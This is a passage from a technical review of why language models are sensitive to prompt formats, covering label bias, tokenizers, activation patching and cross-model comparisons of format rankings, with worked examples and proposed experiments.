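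The study measures how stable each model is, not which templates it does best with, so it has no direct evidence on whether preferences transfer between models. Its results suggest that models could share simple associations, such as the one between laying and eggs, but differ in how a template affects more complex ones. If high-order interactions remain unstable in larger models, those models could have small spreads and still rank formats differently.

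### Comparing the causes

The causes can also interact. For example, an unfamiliar token might weaken the model's attention to the examples, which would increase the effect of label bias.

| Cause | Prediction about transfer | Evidence that it affects format rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Better between models that share a tokenizer | Weak. Tokens do differ, but there is no controlled test, and the separator results don't fit well. |
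| Familiarity | Some agreement wherever training data overlap | Mixed, and mostly from changes in wording. |
| Attention to examples | Agreement on very clear or confusing separators | Weak. Separators have large effects, but the measurements cover one model and don't isolate attention. |
| Label bias | Agreement between models with similar starting biases, otherwise little or none | Moderate. Calibration reduced the variation between formats, but in an old model and with some changes in wording. |
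| Combinations of features | Mostly specific to the model, unless models learn the same combinations | Moderate for LLaMA-2-7B, where single features predict little. Untested across models. |
| Routing between sub-networks | Specific to each mixture-of-experts model | Weak. These models are more sensitive, but the reason is unclear. |

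## What agreement or disagreement shows about the cause

Comparing how models rank prompt formats is not enough to establish why they are sensitive to format. Two models can have opposite rankings for the same reason, so disagreement does not show that the sensitivity is an accident of training. Agreement does not show that models share a mechanism either, because they can arrive at the same ranking for different reasons.

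### Opposite rankings from one mechanism

The same shift in label bias can help one model and hurt another, and over several formats this can reverse the whole ranking of formats from one model to the other. Suppose two language models label reviews as positive or negative, and half of the reviews are positive. Each model starts with a bias *b* towards "Positive", measured in log-odds, and each format adds a shift *s*. Accuracy falls as the total bias, |*b* + *s*|, grows. Three formats have shifts of −1, 0 and +1 for both models. The models differ only in their starting bias, which is +1 for model U and −1 for model V.

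To calculate accuracies, assume that an unbiased model's log-odds for "Positive" would be normally distributed around +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If *t* is the total bias with its sign and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

accuracy = ½ × [Φ(1 + *t*) + Φ(1 − *t*)].

| Shift | U: total bias | U: accuracy | U: share labelled "Positive" | V: total bias | V: accuracy | V: share labelled "Positive" |
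|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.84 | 50% | −2 | 0.58 | 8% |
| 0 | +1 | 0.74 | 74% | −1 | 0.74 | 26% |
| +1 | +2 | 0.58 | 92% | 0 | 0.84 | 50% |

The ranking of formats for model U is the exact reverse of the ranking for model V, even though each format has exactly the same effect on both models.

The shared mechanism can be even harder to detect in a larger group of models. With five models like U and five like V, Kendall's W would be 0, which is less agreement than chance would produce. The pattern would be visible only in the correlations between pairs of models, which would all be 1 or −1. If the preferences were unrelated, the correlations would be scattered around 0.

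A strongly negative correlation is therefore evidence of a common cause, just as a strongly positive one is. The separator results from Su and colleagues include no clear case of a strongly negative correlation on MMLU, where even the lowest is within the range expected by chance.

### Comparing signed shifts

Correlating the signed shifts in label probability instead of the accuracies solves this problem. For each format, a researcher would measure the log-odds of "Positive" in both models. The values would be 0, 1 and 2 for U, and −2, −1 and 0 for V. Their correlation is 1, because a model's starting bias adds the same amount to all its values, which doesn't affect the correlation.

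One way to measure the log-odds is to give the model an empty input such as "N/A", as Zhao and colleagues did. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses this method with the instructions and solved examples unchanged, and records the probability of each label position. Recording positions would also help with formats that rename the options, since the first option is still first when its label changes from A to I. But an empty input is unusual text, and models may react to it differently, so it would be worth checking the result against the average log-odds over real questions.

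When a provider doesn't disclose probabilities, counting how often a model gives each answer would work almost as well. In the table, the share of reviews labelled "Positive" rises from the first format to the third in both models, while one model's accuracy rises and the other's falls. Anyone who has saved the models' answers from an earlier format study could make this comparison without running the models again.

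Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study, which placed irrelevant text before questions, allows a rough check for whether such text pushes models towards the same letter. If it had, all the models would have done better on questions with that letter as the answer and worse on the others. Their changes would then have correlated even if the models had different starting biases. The mean correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, so there is no sign that the irrelevant text had this shared effect. Prompt formats could still behave differently.

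Several studies suggest that the two-number model is plausible. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) argues that the main error in few-shot classification is a shift in how often a model predicts each label, and corrects it by moving the decision threshold. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) finds components that predict the same label for an entire test set. The most biased one predicted "negative" even when all the solved examples were positive. Such components could contribute to a model's starting bias. *UniBias* (2024) removes biased components and reports higher accuracy on 12 datasets and less sensitivity to the prompt.

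Still, none of these studies compares the shifts that the same formats cause in different models. The two-number model gives each format one shift for all questions, and its accuracy can never fall below 50%, so it can't explain LLaMA-2-70B's collapse on task214.

### Agreement without a common mechanism

If models prefer familiar formats, their agreement comes from overlapping training data. Each model could still have learned to use those formats in its own way, so agreement doesn't show that the models work alike internally.

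*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows how much internal processing can differ when the answers are the same. The researchers used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". Their 15 templates varied the order of the names and the wording. For each prompt that a model completed correctly, they traced its circuit, the set of components and signals that led to the answer. They then grouped prompts with similar circuits.

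The circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M fell into many smaller groups according to the wording. Both models answered all these prompts correctly, so the difference didn't appear in their outputs. This shows that two models can solve the same task with differently organised circuits. The models are small and old, and the prompts varied in wording and word order, so the result doesn't show how models process separators or casing.

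Two models can also agree on which formats work best because the same answer parser scores both and fails to read their replies to one of the formats. Scoring the same replies again with a more tolerant parser would show whether the agreement remains.

A benchmark's customary format is harder to rule out as a cause of agreement. Many models have probably seen public test questions during training, laid out in the usual way. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions but can recall them only when the questions appear in that layout, and otherwise answers 60% correctly. It would score 64% with the customary format (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60%) and 60% with any other. All such models would do best with the same format, by 4 points, which is more than GPT-4.1's average spread of 3.2 points in the study by Seleznyov and colleagues. This explanation is easy to test, because the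 lead should disappear on newly written questions.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call format preferences arbitrary may mean that they have nothing to do with the meaning of the prompt, that nobody can predict them, or that they would change if the model were trained again. These claims need different evidence:

| Meaning of "arbitrary" | Direct test | What transfer data can add |
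|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to meaning | Check that all the formats ask the same thing | Nothing |
| Unpredictable from known features | Predict the accuracy of formats left out of the analysis | A little, since another model's ranking is one more possible predictor |
| Different after retraining | Train again with a new random seed | Strong agreement counts against it, while weak agreement leaves it open |

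Models can share a preference even when it seems arbitrary. The exclamation mark's success as a separator has nothing to do with the meaning of the questions, and no known feature explains it. But it worked well for open models from three developers, so a retrained version of one of them would probably do well with it too.

Whether we can predict a preference depends on what we know. In the label-bias example, we can't tell from any description of the three formats which one suits a new model, but we can work out the whole ranking once we know the model's starting bias. The effect of short prefixes in Vera Zúñiga's experiment is completely repeatable. We can't predict it yet, but a new explanation might let us.

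Transfer data are most useful for the claim about retraining, but only when models agree. If separately trained models agree strongly, and the scoring and benchmark don't explain the agreement, their preferences are unlikely to depend on the random seed. If they disagree, the cause could be the seed, the data, the tokenizer or the tuning.

Comparing two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds avoids this problem, provided the experiment records label probabilities as well as accuracy. Each format might cause the same shift in both models, but the models might start with different biases. Their format rankings would then disagree even though retraining had changed only the starting bias, a single number per model, and measuring that bias would be enough to predict each ranking.

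### Changing only the tokenizer

A trained model's tokenizer can't simply be replaced, because the model has learned vectors for that tokenizer's tokens. To vary the tokenizer, a researcher has to train the same model once with each one. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did this with 14 existing tokenizers in *TokSuite*. Their models each have about a billion parameters, with the same architecture, sources of training text and number of training tokens. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies also start training with the same vectors in each model.

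They tested these models on simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, with changes such as typos, odd spacing and mathematical notation. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. The average drop across all the changes ranged from 0.17 for the TokenMonster tokenizer to 0.27 for Tekken. Identically trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, so size made less difference than the choice of tokenizer.

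A tokenizer can determine which change hurts a model most. Styled Unicode characters, such as circled letters, were the most damaging kind of change for 13 of the 14 models, with drops of 0.51 to 0.61. The drop was only 0.11 for the model with the XGLM tokenizer, because this tokenizer converts styled characters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. This cause of disagreement would apply to any model with that tokenizer.

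Altıntaş and colleagues released their 14 models but didn't rank prompt formats, so someone could still test all the models with formats from Sclar and colleagues' grammar. If the rankings were nearly the same, tokenization could hardly be a major cause of disagreement. If they differed, the tokenizer would be the most likely cause, but each tokenizer has only one training run. Measuring how much the rankings vary between runs would take at least two seeds with the same tokenizer.

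When models with different tokenizers are trained on the same number of tokens, the amount of text varies, from about 100 GB with a byte-level tokenizer to 471 GB with Gemma 2's. A check with four models trained on equal amounts of text suggests that the amount of text doesn't explain the differences in robustness.

### Intervening in two models

Activation patching is the most direct test of an internal explanation. A researcher records the output of one component while a model processes a prompt that works, then inserts that output while the model processes a prompt that fails. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the component was involved in the failure. Repeating the test in a second model would show whether the explanation holds there too.

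In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used patching to study why some prompts fail. They looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. For instance, when Llama 3.1 8B has to name a capital, the output of one head translates into words such as "cities". On average, 73% of the heads identified for a task were the same whether the prompt contained an instruction or worked examples.

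These heads were more active when a prompt led to the right answer. Inserting a scaled-up average of their output from successful prompts fixed some of the failed prompts. Output from a related but different task didn't have the same effect, so stronger activity alone doesn't explain the repair. But the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance across 17 tasks, so other components must matter too.

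The prompts differed in wording and style. To apply the idea to format, one would record these heads' activations under a model's best and worst layouts of the same prompt, then patch the activations from the best layout into the worst. If weak task heads explain format sensitivity in general, this patching should work in several models, even if different formats weaken the heads in each.

Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama has no natural counterpart in Qwen, so comparing the two models means matching components by what they do. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) does this for prompt cues that favour one answer, such as a suggested answer. It calls heads "readers" if they attend mostly to the suggested letter, and "writers" if they strongly affect the answer while attending elsewhere. With these labels, researchers can look for the same circuit in several model families.

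The results also show why such a comparison needs controls. In three of the models, only one of the listed readers was among the eight heads with the largest effects under patching, so attention to the letter poorly predicted a head's influence on the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on three random heads from the same layers also reversed ten of the changed answers. That number fell to three when the writers were held fixed, so the route through the writers was not specific to the readers.

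Franco and colleagues found that one attention head in GPT-2 moves the correct name to the output for both orders of the names, but responds to different signals in each case. So a successful repair in two models would show that matching components matter in both, but not that the format had disturbed them in the same way.

### Evidence from comparing internal changes

*Surrogate Fidelity* makes the broadest comparison of causes across models, though for deleted text rather than format. It covers 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each yes-or-no question about a passage, the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds of the answer changed. They then calculated r², the squared correlation between two models' results:

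| Compared between models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Change in log-odds after a deletion | 0.45 |
| Average attention to each part of the prompt | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Direction of the internal change relative to the answer | 0.20 |

The last three rows cover only the open models. Models agreed more about the answers than about which sentences mattered, but much of the agreement on answers came from both models getting the same questions right. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappeared.

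A deletion that changed one model's internal state a lot usually did the same in another, but often shifted the two models' answers in different directions. If formats work the same way, a layout could be unusual for two models but work well for only one of them.

Similar attention patterns are even weaker evidence of a common cause. One model's average attention to a sentence explained almost none of the effect of deleting that sentence in another model, with a median r² of 0.002. Finding the same attention pattern in Qwen therefore wouldn't be enough to extend Su and colleagues' explanation of good separators beyond Llama 3.1 8B.

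Models often attend strongly to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Vera Zúñiga tested whether this explains the effect of adding a special start token. If it did, a stronger sink should have gone with a larger share of fixed points. The two moved in the same direction in only two of five models, about what guessing would achieve. However, the inputs were random tokens, and the sink behaved more consistently on real text, so the explanation may still hold for ordinary prompts.

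### What a researcher could claim

No published study seems to have compared signed format shifts across models, ranked formats on models that differ only in their tokenizers, or repaired a bad format by patching matching components in two models. Someone who has explained format sensitivity in one model could draw different conclusions depending on how these experiments turned out:

| Result | What it would mean for the explanation |
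|---|---|
| Signed shifts agree, accuracies don't | The account of how formats shift answers may hold elsewhere. Predicting the best format requires each model's starting bias. |
| Accuracies agree, signed shifts don't | The same formats may be good choices for both models, but the explanation covers only the first. The parser and the benchmark need checking. |
| Changing only the tokenizer changes the ranking more than changing the seed does | The explanation should refer to tokens, and may fail for models that split the format differently. |
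| Signed shifts agree, but patching works in only one model | The models respond alike, probably through different components. The explanation holds for the behaviour but not for the internals. |
| Signed shifts agree, and patching matched components repairs bad formats in both | The explanation probably holds for both models on the tasks tested. |
| Neither the shifts nor the repairs agree | The explanation is specific to one model, although the method that produced it may work on others. |

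Two models are too few to support a general claim. In the first two mid-range models Vera Zúñiga tested, all 18 changes to the context lowered the share of fixed points. But in two of the next seven models, some changes raised the share and others lowered it, so the pattern did not hold for every model.

Outside researchers can't use patching on closed models, but they can still use deletions and label counts. *Surrogate Fidelity* finds that an explanation may carry over from one model to another for some prompts and not for others. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5 14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining two thirds of the prompts. Researchers could check in the same way whether an explanation carries over better for formats with large effects than for the many that hardly change the answer.
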